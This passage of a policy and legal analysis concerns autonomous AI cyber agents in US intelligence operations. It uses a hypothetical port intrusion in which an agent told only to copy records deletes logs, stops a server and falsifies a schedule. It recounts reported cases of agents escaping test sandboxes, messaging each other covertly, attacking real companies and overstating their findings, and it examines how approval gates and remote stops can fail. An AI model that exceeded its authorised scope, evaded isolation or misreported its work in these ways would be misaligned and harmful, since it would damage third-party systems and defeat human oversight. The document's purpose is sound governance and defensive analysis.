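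The word "may" makes this duty suitable for agents. At the port, an agency would need only reason to believe that the false schedule might have required a finding, without having to decide whether it was covert action. Both the NSA and the CIA would have that reason unless an existing finding clearly covered the step. The Board's weakness is that it works for the President and relies largely on information from the agencies whose conduct is in question.

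The Defense Department has a broader category, "questionable intelligence activity", which also includes breaches of its own policies. Its 2017 directive on intelligence oversight requires immediate reports of especially significant or sensitive matters and quarterly reports of the rest. Possible damage to foreign relations can make a matter sensitive, so a delayed foreign ship would probably qualify. The directive applies to the NSA and military intelligence units. If Cyber Command classifies the copying as military preparation, its officers may conclude that they do not have to file these reports.

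An inspector general, the independent investigator inside an agency, provides a reporting route that depends less on the agency's leaders. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem must report it immediately to the agency head, who then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress and may add comments. An operator who thinks managers are hiding the altered schedule can also complain to the inspector general.

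Section 3091 separately requires the President to ensure that the intelligence committees hear promptly about any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action taken or planned, but it sets no fixed deadline. This duty applies only to activity that is actually illegal, so an agency that has not decided on the classification can delay the report. The committees' best protection is the duty to report significant failures, which applies whether or not the step was illegal.

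Agency heads must also tell the Attorney General about possible federal crimes by their employees. The main federal hacking statute exempts "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity, but the false schedule may not qualify. Prosecution would be unlikely if nobody meant to alter the port's data, but more likely for an employee who found the alteration and deliberately left it in place.

### The deadlines in hours

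The timeline below combines the duties of all four operators. It assumes the operators notice the false schedule at hour 75 and that the intelligence agency decides at hour 96 that the matter is reportable. An inspector general sends a report to the head of the agency at hour 120. In the covert action version, the President orally approves a continued delay at hour 76.

| Hour | What happens or falls due | Whom it concerns |
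|---|---|---|
| 70 | The agent alters the schedule | Everyone |
| 75 | Operators stop the agent and preserve evidence; immediate reports begin | Everyone; the contractor tells the National Coordination Center, and Defense Department intelligence staff report a serious matter internally |
| 76 | Someone records the President's decision in writing before the delay continues as covert action | CIA or NSA |
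| 118 | Written notice to the congressional defense committees, if section 395 applies | Secretary of Defense, for Cyber Command |
| 124 | Last hour for turning the President's decision into a written finding | President |
| 288 | Last hour for sending the inspector general's report to Congress | Head of the agency |
| 432 | Written notice of a significant activity or failure to the intelligence committees | NSA or CIA |
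| After the quarter ends, which is hour 2,280 at the latest | Quarterly briefing to the defense committees and quarterly oversight reports | Cyber Command, and intelligence agencies for less serious matters |

Reporting an illegal activity to the intelligence committees has no row because it has no fixed deadline. If the agency already believes at hour 96 that the step was illegal, a report at hour 432 would be hard to call prompt.

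The deadline at hour 118 is cautious because it counts from the alteration. The Secretary could argue that no one intended an effect until a commander decided at hour 75 to leave the schedule in place. That would move the deadline to at least hour 123.

Most of the other deadlines start when somebody discovers the problem or makes a decision about it. If the agency's lawyers take two weeks to decide that the matter is reportable, the committees could wait four weeks for their notice. If nobody reads the agent's logs, nearly all of these deadlines may never start.

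### The state's responsibility

The port's government will care little about which approval was missing. Malik and colleagues argue that international responsibility for a state's autonomous cyber system should begin with Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but much of the text is widely accepted as customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state, and the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command are all organs of the United States.

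Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct still counts as the state's when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The United States therefore could not excuse the false schedule by showing that it had approved only copying. The organ here is the agency that ran the AI agent, so the agent itself does not have to be one. A state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders while on duty, and it would be odd if it could escape responsibility by using a program that disobeys its instructions.

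The delay must also breach an international obligation, and governments disagree about which obligations apply to this kind of interference. The port's government would also have to prove who caused the delay. Malik and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, for the view that traffic from another government's infrastructure is usually not enough proof.

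A contractor is not ordinarily an organ of the state. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and Article 7 also applies to them. If Article 5 does not apply, the port's government would have to rely on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that financing and equipping a rebel force, and even choosing its targets, did not by themselves make the force's conduct attributable to the United States.

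Written directions to a contractor make the copying easy to attribute under Article 8, but the false schedule departed from those directions. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, attribution of such conduct depends on whether it was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Because the delay helped the agent track shipments, a tribunal could reasonably call the false schedule incidental.

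### The commander who had no warning

Holding an individual commander responsible is harder. Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Nothing at the port was an international crime, but the problem would arise if, in wartime, an agent ordered only to copy data from the local grid cut the power to a hospital.

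Malik and colleagues identify two obstacles to holding a commander liable: software cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime to be liable for, and an agent can act too fast for anyone to receive a warning. In the 2004 *Blaškić* case, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard. It required information, actually available to the commander, that put him on notice of offences, and held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Knowing only that an agent has the permissions to shut down a power station would probably not meet that standard.

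The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter with military commanders because it also covers those who "should have known". It could apply to a commander who ignored obvious signs that an agent was unreliable. However, the United States is not a party to the statute, and it would still be unclear whether an agent counts as a subordinate.

Investigators can also check a commander's claim to have had no warning. At the port, the server shutdown at hour 52 came 18 hours before the false schedule. A commander who knew of the shutdown and let the agent continue had been warned that it would interfere with the port, even if the false schedule came as a surprise. Bad test results before launch would be another warning.

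If testing revealed no problems and the harmful step took only seconds, probably no one is liable under international criminal law. US military law requires less for a conviction, since a service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect, such as by failing to monitor an agent as ordered. Punishing a commander who did everything the rules required would be unfair. The state would still be responsible, and investigators should turn to the official who approved an agent with permission to do such damage.

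The *Blaškić* standard gives commanders a reason to avoid thorough testing, because the results may later count as notice. The "should have known" standard weakens that incentive, and so would a rule that makes testing one of the commander's duties.

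## Judging before launch whether the agent will keep to its task

An official who approves the port operation needs to know roughly how likely the agent is to do more than copy. If the official could have foreseen trouble, the false schedule will be hard to call an accident. The public evidence comes from one well-documented spying campaign and several accidents during tests in 2026. The official's organisation can add to this evidence by testing the agent it plans to use.

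### How much agents do alone

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had the company's AI model, Claude, do most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated from the number and speed of the requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own.

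Besides choosing the targets and approving which data to take, people had to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in, and the use of stolen passwords to get further. These reviews were short. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. The percentage therefore measures how the work was divided, not who controlled the operation.

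The approvals covered entry and theft but not changes to the target. When the AI copied one database, it also created a permanent backdoor account, and the human review came only at the end. An agency that adopted the same approval points would have no check when its agent altered a loading schedule.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the AI went beyond what its operators wanted. They misled it by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. But the AI often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Models have become much more capable since then, but an official should still not rely on an agent's own report that it kept to its task.

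### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

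The agents got around these controls through a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then looked for answers on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

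Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then, its investigators had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

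OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. The crash is the closest real parallel to the stoppage at hour 52, because the agents disabled a service they were only trying to use.

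Impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept working because they wrongly assumed that the grading software also checked how they had found it. An open-ended order to track arms shipments could create similar pressure, because the agent would never finish the task.

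In one exchange, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything. Some other agents refused to take part, so the same model did not always behave the same way.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions set no limits on where to look and described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a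 misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was staged, then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

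The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Both AI companies had reasons to present themselves well, but Hugging Face's separate disclosure matches OpenAI's account of the main events.

### Exceeding the task and attacking on orders

An agent can damage the wrong system because it ignores its limits, or because it has orders to attack and mistakes the target.

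| Case | Task | Boundary | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign, 2025 | Steal information from about 30 organisations | Human approval at certain stages | Apparently what their operators wanted |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Exploit a piece of test software | Isolated computers | Defeated the isolation and broke into other companies |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Break into a fictional company | A simulation, according to the instructions | Attacked real companies through an open connection |
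| Port example | Copy cargo records | Copying only | Falsified a loading schedule |

OpenAI's agents had permission to attack one program but used the same skills on unrelated systems. Anthropic's agents had been told to attack, and usually their mistake was about which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic therefore sees its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That explanation is weakest for the four Opus runs, because the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

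The remedies also differ. Better information about the target helps an agent that would otherwise confuse two networks, but does little for one that disregards a boundary it has recognised. The legal position is different again when a commander orders an agent to disable a server. The agent has not shifted from spying to attacking when the server stops, because the commander chose that effect and needs authority for it from the start.

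These cases show that agents sometimes treat a limit as one more obstacle to the goal, and the false schedule at the port would come from the same tendency. But none of them shows an agent with orders only to spy turning to sabotage. The agents in the 2026 tests were all told to attack something, which may have made them more aggressive than an agent sent only to spy would be.

### What the US Army is building

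Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's cyber operations, wants agents that attack on orders, through a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, quotes a document for contractors that describes software "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise "identified threats/targets". Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, cites a requirement on a public web page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight".

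Offensive missions are the programme's main focus, according to a leaked question-and-answer document that Stanciuc describes. Neutralising a threat can mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily", or deleting it from the target. It is unclear whether a "threat" is malicious software on a device or the device itself, which matters to anyone who relies on the device.

The tool must also work in "air-gapped" systems, which are cut off from outside networks. An agent there usually couldn't ask for permission, so officials would have to decide before launch which effects to permit. Testing would then largely replace the conversation that an operator now has with a lawyer.

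The Army and its partner organisation picked one company's bid on 8 October 2026. In their slides, they had planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. But in October there was still no contract, so the prototype has probably been delayed.

Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) already uses agents for defence. DefenseScoop reported in August that it had 17 agent-based teams searching the Defense Department's network every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October a task force had mapped out a complete protection team of agents. It trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and later lets them work on the Army's own network, with people checking and retraining them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said none of them "have strayed to this point" and described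 loosening the guardrails step by step.

Eubank's record is encouraging, but the agents had narrow roles on a network that the Army controls. The record also includes only the cases where someone noticed an agent straying from its task, and Anthropic did not notice its own incidents for about three months.

Commanders say that people remain in charge. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny said that US Cyber Command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and that it proves a model does what the command says before using it.

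These statements are compatible with ECHOTRIBBLE's "minimal human oversight" if they describe present practice and the programme describes a later tool. Eubank clearly expects AI's role to grow. In April he told reporters that AI was "not just about augmenting the human", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), though the article covered a defence exercise.

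The phrase "human in the loop" can also describe loose supervision. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with the human team daily. At the port, checks at hours 48 and 72 would have caught the server shutdown and the false schedule only after they had happened.

### What a test on a cyber range can show

Before the port operation, testers could build a copy of a port's network as a cyber range, an artificial network used for training or testing. They could then give the agent its real instructions and run it many times. They would count the runs in which the agent acted outside its approved scope, and record what it did. They should count deleted log entries and false loading schedules separately, because an official might accept a risk of the first but not of the second.

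The test range has to include conditions that make the agent likely to stray from its task. Testers could make some tasks impossible, let cargo records disappear when a ship sails, and leave the loading schedule editable. They could also have a second agent send a message that looks like an approval. Without such conditions, passing the test would be weak evidence that the agent will keep to its task after launch.

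Testers learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If the agent falsifies schedules on the range, it may well do so in a real port. If it never does, the testers have learned only that the behaviour is uncommon under the conditions they thought of. Even to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. After 500 clean runs, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 170.

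The result also applies only to the setup the testers used. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An agency that relied on the lower rate but used its own instructions and tools might therefore underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

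Government hackers may not be able to use the safest setup, because safeguards like those on Anthropic's public models could block an authorised intrusion. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Hugging Face had a similar problem as a defender, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its servers. Government hackers can more easily give an agent clear instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

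### From a rate to a risk

Suppose the tests show that an agent exceeds its scope in 1 run in 1,000, and an agency plans 500 runs over a year. Each run has a 0.999 chance of staying within scope. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The chance of at least one failure across 500 runs is 1 − 0.61, or about 39 per cent. An official who approves a single run sees a 0.1 per cent risk and may reasonably sign. If 500 officials each do this, nobody has decided whether the agency should accept a 39 per cent risk, so someone has to approve the programme as a whole.

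A "run" must also mean the same thing in the test and in the operation. If the agent exceeds its scope in 1 of every 1,000 one-hour tests, and the risk is the same in every hour, it has about a 7 per cent chance of exceeding its scope at least once in a 70-hour operation.

Anthropic's review gives a much lower rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which would mean about a 2 per cent chance of at least one break-in in 500 runs. But the review counted break-ins at real organisations, not every action outside the task, and a break-in required a real target within reach. An agent in a foreign port is surrounded by real systems, so the rate is a poor estimate of what would happen there.

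### Why the runs may not be independent

The 39 per cent figure assumes that runs are independent. Anthropic's incidents cast doubt on this, because four of the six runs involved the same scenario and the same confusing company name. An average failure rate can hide differences between tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, and the agent exceeds its scope in 1 in 100 attempts at those tasks but never at the others, the average is still 1 in 1,000. But if all 500 runs are impossible tasks, the chance of at least one failure rises to more than 99 per cent.

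Agents can also influence each other. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery became available to every agent that read the message board, so a rate measured on agents working alone would have been far too low. The same could happen if an agency's agents share a memory or a set of stolen passwords.

Shared weaknesses can make a first failure less likely but more widespread. If all 500 agents always behaved identically, because they ran the same model in the same conditions, the chance of any failure would be only 1 in 1,000, but a failure would occur in all 500 networks at once. A commander who expects isolated accidents may have no plan for simultaneous failures.

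Defenders can cause failures deliberately. The Army's April exercise explored how to lure and manipulate an adversary's agents, and a foreign port's security staff could try the same against an American agent. Once they find a message that makes the agent leave its task, they can use it every time, and the failure rate measured on the range is no longer a good guide to how often the agent will fail.

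### The range and the live network

A cyber range reproduces only what its builders know about the real network. The port agent stopped cargo handling at hour 52 because the port depended on a monitoring server in a way nobody had foreseen. A range modeled on the port would probably have left out that dependency, so the agent could have passed every test there and still caused the stoppage.

Agents may also behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a staged one, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An agent trained on cyber ranges could make the same mistake in a foreign port and take risks there that it would otherwise avoid. An agent that recognises a range may also behave well there only because it expects to be graded.

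The restraint Anthropic most wanted to see was stopping on discovering that a target is real. That would not help at the port, where the agent is supposed to be in a real network. The port agent has to stop when its next action falls outside its approval, and testers need to measure that behaviour separately.

Ranges can also fail to contain the agent. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents found previously unknown flaws in it, and Anthropic's models needed only an open connection to get out. A government that tests an attacking agent therefore needs to monitor the test as closely as it would a live operation.

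Army Cyber Command moves an agent from a test range to a friendly network, which closes part of the gap between testing and real operations because the agent encounters real users and real faults. The Army can inspect its own network beforehand and repair it afterwards, but it can't do either in a foreign port, so the first operation there is still partly a test.

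## Setting limits so that the agent cannot shift without approval

Tests cannot establish that an agent will never falsify a loading schedule, so the operators also need barriers that stop it if it tries. An instruction in the prompt is a weak barrier, since some agents in the 2026 tests exceeded limits they had recognised. It is better to put limits in the software that carries out the model's proposed actions, because that software can block an action regardless of why the model proposed it.

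An official who launches an agent without such limits will also struggle to claim that the result was unforeseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues from negligence law that published incidents have made agents' unpredictability part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, no responsible official could authorise an agent of this kind without measures that restrict its authority and allow someone to revoke it. Negligence law would rarely decide a dispute about a secret intrusion, but an inspector general could reason the same way.

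### From a written approval to technical limits

The official approved copying records from the port's network. A lawyer and an engineer have to turn that into rules that software can apply thousands of times without asking what the official meant. For the port agent, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the approval | Technical limit | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Named targets | Four cargo databases and the machines on the way to them | Entering an American shipping line's network with a stolen password |
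| Permitted classes of action | Log in, search, read and copy | Deleting logs, stopping a server, altering a schedule |
| Maximum effect | No service stops, and copying uses only a small share of the network's capacity | Slowing the port's computers by copying too fast |
| Expiry time | Access ends at hour 72 | Tracking shipments indefinitely |
| Default | Stop and ask if the software cannot classify an action | A command that fits none of the permitted classes |

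Naming targets is hard because networks change. The port may give a server's address to another machine overnight, so the software should check something more stable, such as the machine's cryptographic key. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with drones. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. If the port moves its cargo records to a commercial cloud service halfway through the operation, the agent should stop rather than follow them.

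Limits on classes of action are easy to enforce if each of the agent's tools does one thing, such as copying a file. Many agents have a command line instead, where a single line of text can copy a file, delete it or start a program that does both. The software enforcing the limits then has to work out what a command will do before it runs, which is sometimes impossible. Even reading data can do damage, because a very large search may lock a database that the port's staff are trying to use.

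The maximum effect is the hardest limit to write. The official cares about cranes and ships, but the software can detect only files, programs and network traffic, so it cannot apply a rule like "delay no cargo". Engineers have to set limits on things it can measure instead, such as how many records the agent changes or how long a service stays off. None of these measurements would have revealed that cargo handling depended on the monitoring server. When nobody knows what relies on a machine, the only safe limit is to bar the agent from changing anything on it.

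The operators' side should track when the approval expires, so that the agent cannot extend it. The approval should also let the agent remove its own tools before the deadline, because otherwise a backdoor may remain after the permission to use it has expired.

Stopping when in doubt has a precedent in policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Stopping by default will cause false alarms, which will be frequent at first because the engineers cannot list every harmless command.

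Writing the limits forces officials to make decisions that the original wording let them avoid. An order to copy records does not cover deleting log entries. The deletion at hour 30 probably still counted as collection, but the software must be set to allow or forbid it before launch. The official should therefore sign both the list of limits and the order it came from.

### Four ways to block the shift

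The most restrictive design gives the agent only tools that cannot write, delete or stop anything on the target, so it could not have taken any of the three unapproved steps. However, the port is more likely to find the agent, because it cannot silence an alarm or delete its log entries, including the ordinary traces of a login. Without a backdoor, it may also lose its access when somebody changes a password. The design fails if a tool can do more than its makers realised. For example, if a search tool passes the agent's text straight to a database, the agent could use it to send an instruction to change a record. The design fails completely if the agent can write and run its own programs, because it can then build the functions that the operators left out.

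An approval gate is a technical barrier that blocks a class of actions until a named person permits them. The agent can propose to shut down the monitoring server, but the software holds the command until that person answers. This prevents the agent from causing effects that nobody chose, while officials can still approve an effect they want. Waiting for approval slows the operation, and if the agent runs inside the port's network, defenders might notice the traffic from each request. A gate fails when the software does not recognise an action as one it should hold, which can happen if the agent reaches the same result through many small edits.

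The person who reviews the agent's request also needs the legal power to approve it. An NSA supervisor cannot approve covert action, so if the agent asks to falsify the schedule, she should see a warning that it has tried to go outside its task, with no option to approve the request. At Cyber Command, the request could go to an officer with delegated authority over effects. The answer must come through a channel that no agent can write to, because one agent in OpenAI's tests mistook another agent's message for permission.

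Operators can divide the work between two agents with separate credentials. The collection agent has no means of attack, and the attack agent stays switched off until an official orders a disruption. This prevents a collection task from growing into an attack, and it would suit the NSA and Cyber Command, which could run one agent each. The handover is slow, however, because the attack agent has to break in separately or take over the existing access. A second intrusion would also make detection more likely.

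The weak point of this design is that the most powerful credentials belong to the port. A collection agent that steals an administrator's password can stop servers whatever credentials its operators withheld, so the separation has to cover tools as well. The agents should also be unable to instruct each other. Otherwise, if the collection agent reports that a server is in the way, the effects agent might treat the report as an order.

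A remote stop lets an operator halt the agent from outside. It limits how long a mistake lasts but does not prevent the first one. The stop requires a communication channel to the agent, and that channel could help the port identify who is behind the intrusion. A defender who discovers the stop signal can also use it to halt the agent. The stop fails if nobody is monitoring the agent or if the signal does not reach sub-agents it has created. Some commercial products put the stop beyond the agent's reach. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its isolated environment.

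At the port, the four designs would have had quite different results:

| Design | Hour 30: log entries | Hour 52: monitoring server | Hour 70: loading schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that cannot alter the target | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approval gate | Held, and a reviewer would probably agree | Held, but a reviewer might agree | Held, and a reviewer should refuse |
| Separate agent for effects | Allowed if the operators count it as collection | Blocked unless the agent can use the port's own passwords to stop programs | Blocked unless the agent can use the port's own passwords to edit records |
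| Remote stop | Too late | Too late for the shutdown | Prevented if an operator reacts to the shutdown in time |

The approval gate might not have prevented the shutdown at hour 52. A reviewer would have seen a request to switch off one monitoring server so that the agent could stay hidden. Nobody knew that the cargo system depended on that server, so even a careful reviewer might have approved it. Her approval would have made the shutdown a human decision, but the cranes would still have stopped.

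For the operation the official approved, the best choice is tools that cannot alter the target, with a remote stop in case one of them has a flaw. If the operators cannot stay hidden without deleting logs, they can add a tool that deletes only the entries the agent caused. If the government might later want to delay ships, it should use a separate agent, because a collection agent with a gate would still be able to delay them.

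### How many reviewers the gates need

One agent's requests are easy to handle, but the work grows with the number of agents. Suppose an agency runs 200 agents, each agent meets three gated actions an hour, and each review takes ten minutes:

200 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 minutes of review per hour, or 100 reviewers

The agency needs 100 people at their desks at any moment. Filling those desks day and night takes 16,800 hours a week, or 420 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays or illness. Each of them needs either the power to approve an effect or quick access to someone who has it.

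A classifier, a program that sorts the gated actions and sends only the doubtful ones to reviewers, would sharply reduce the number people must review. If only 1 action in 50 needs a person, reviewers receive 12 an hour, which is 120 minutes of work. Two reviewers could handle that on average, but they would have no slack, and requests would pile up whenever several arrived together. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, a third reviewer would cut the average wait to between four and five minutes.

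The classifier then makes the legal decision in the other 49 of every 50 cases. The 200 agents reach 14,400 gated actions a day. People review 288 of these, and the classifier decides the remaining 14,112. If it wrongly permits 1 in 1,000 of those, about 14 actions a day go ahead without anyone having chosen them, when a person should have stopped or at least examined them. The agency installed the gates to prevent this.

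This delegation is easier to defend if the classifier applies fixed rules that an official has signed. For example, an official can decide once that the agent may delete its own log entries on four named machines, and the classifier can then apply that decision each time. Lawyers disagree about which steps are "essential" to collection, so it is harder to defend leaving that judgment to a model. The agency can have one more reviewer check a random 1 in 100 of the classifier's decisions, or about six an hour. That would show how often the classifier is wrong, but only after the agents had acted.

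Reducing the number of gated actions may be better. An agent that attempts three gated actions an hour probably has tools it doesn't need for collection, and removing them costs less than hiring reviewers.

### Hurried approval

An agency short of staff will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Cutting each one to two minutes would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 100 to 20. But a reviewer has to find out what a command does, who relies on the machine, and whether the agent could wait. In two minutes she can do little more than read the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. Short reviews were enough for the operators of the Chinese campaign because they were not trying to protect the target.

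Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one out of habit, with almost no thought. The record will then show a named person's consent, and an investigator might give that consent more weight than it deserves.

The software can help by showing the exact command and target separately from the agent's description of them. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the software should refuse the action, because otherwise requests would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers were busy. Supervisors can also insert fake requests that should be rejected and count how many reviewers approve. If reviewers approve many of them, the agency should run fewer agents until it has more reviewers.

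### Lost communications

Approval gates and remote stops depend on a connection that a secret intrusion may lose for hours. If the agent runs on the operators' own computers and only reaches into the port's network, losing the connection stops it, although any program it has left there may keep working. If the agent runs inside the port's network, officials have to decide before launch what it may do on its own.

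One solution is a permission that lapses unless the operators renew it. With a renewal every 30 minutes, the agent can act for no more than 30 minutes after it loses contact. A shorter interval gives tighter control but creates more traffic for the port's defenders to notice. Even at 30 minutes, a 70-hour operation needs about 140 renewals. Defenders could also stop the agent by blocking its traffic, but in a collection operation that is usually an acceptable loss because the agent can try again later.

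An agent that has begun to cause an effect cannot always stop safely. If it has orders to switch off a server for ten minutes and loses contact after five, stopping would leave the server off. The approval for an effects operation should therefore specify what state the agent must leave the target in, and permit the steps needed to restore the target to that state.

The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work on air-gapped systems, where a stop signal cannot reach it either. Officials would have to limit the agent to copying data, or else approve a short list of effects in advance, each with a target and an expiry time. The agent should do nothing in any situation those limits do not cover.

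### What US policy requires

No public US rule specifically requires an agent to stop for approval between spying and attacking. Directive 3000.09 would come closest if it applied. It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and operators must have clear procedures for deactivating them. Most such weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms or intended missions requires a new approval. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service.

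DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the 2023 text of the directive as the first major update since 2012. That text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and, separately, systems that are not weapons. Deleting the cyberspace exclusion would therefore not necessarily bring under the directive an agent that has orders only to copy records, even if it could shut down a port.

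The directive reproduces the AI ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020, which cover the department's AI in general. One calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That supports a remote stop for a Cyber Command agent, but it does not specify who must approve an effect.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary until 3 September to issue it and required annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no new version appears to be public as of early December 2026. Until one appears, lawyers should work from the 2023 text, including its exclusion of cyberspace systems. Members of the defense committees can check whether the directive has changed,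 because the Secretary must notify them of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

NSPM-11 does not mention the exclusion, so it is unclear whether an update would cover cyber agents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would bring the directive closer to covering cyber agents, which consist entirely of software. Just Security notes that it is unclear where AI that plans and carries out several steps fits in the present definitions. In a letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents.

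Congress may write its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill in June with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The framework stresses human judgment but urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems in the cyberspace provisions of its own text.

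NSPM-11 applies more widely than Directive 3000.09 because it covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A controllable system must let people monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A port agent that runs unwatched for hours arguably does not meet this requirement. Neither does one whose operators read its log but cannot tell that the cranes have stopped, because the stoppage is one of the outcomes they must be able to monitor.

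The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American personnel depend on. An agency therefore could not rely on the model's developer to decide on its own to cut off a misbehaving agent, so it needs a remote stop that its own staff control.

Other parts of NSPM-11 favour fewer checks. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Because an approval gate is a kind of barrier, an agency that wants to keep one should be able to point to the requirement for controllability and to the instruction that the updated directive ensure AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities".

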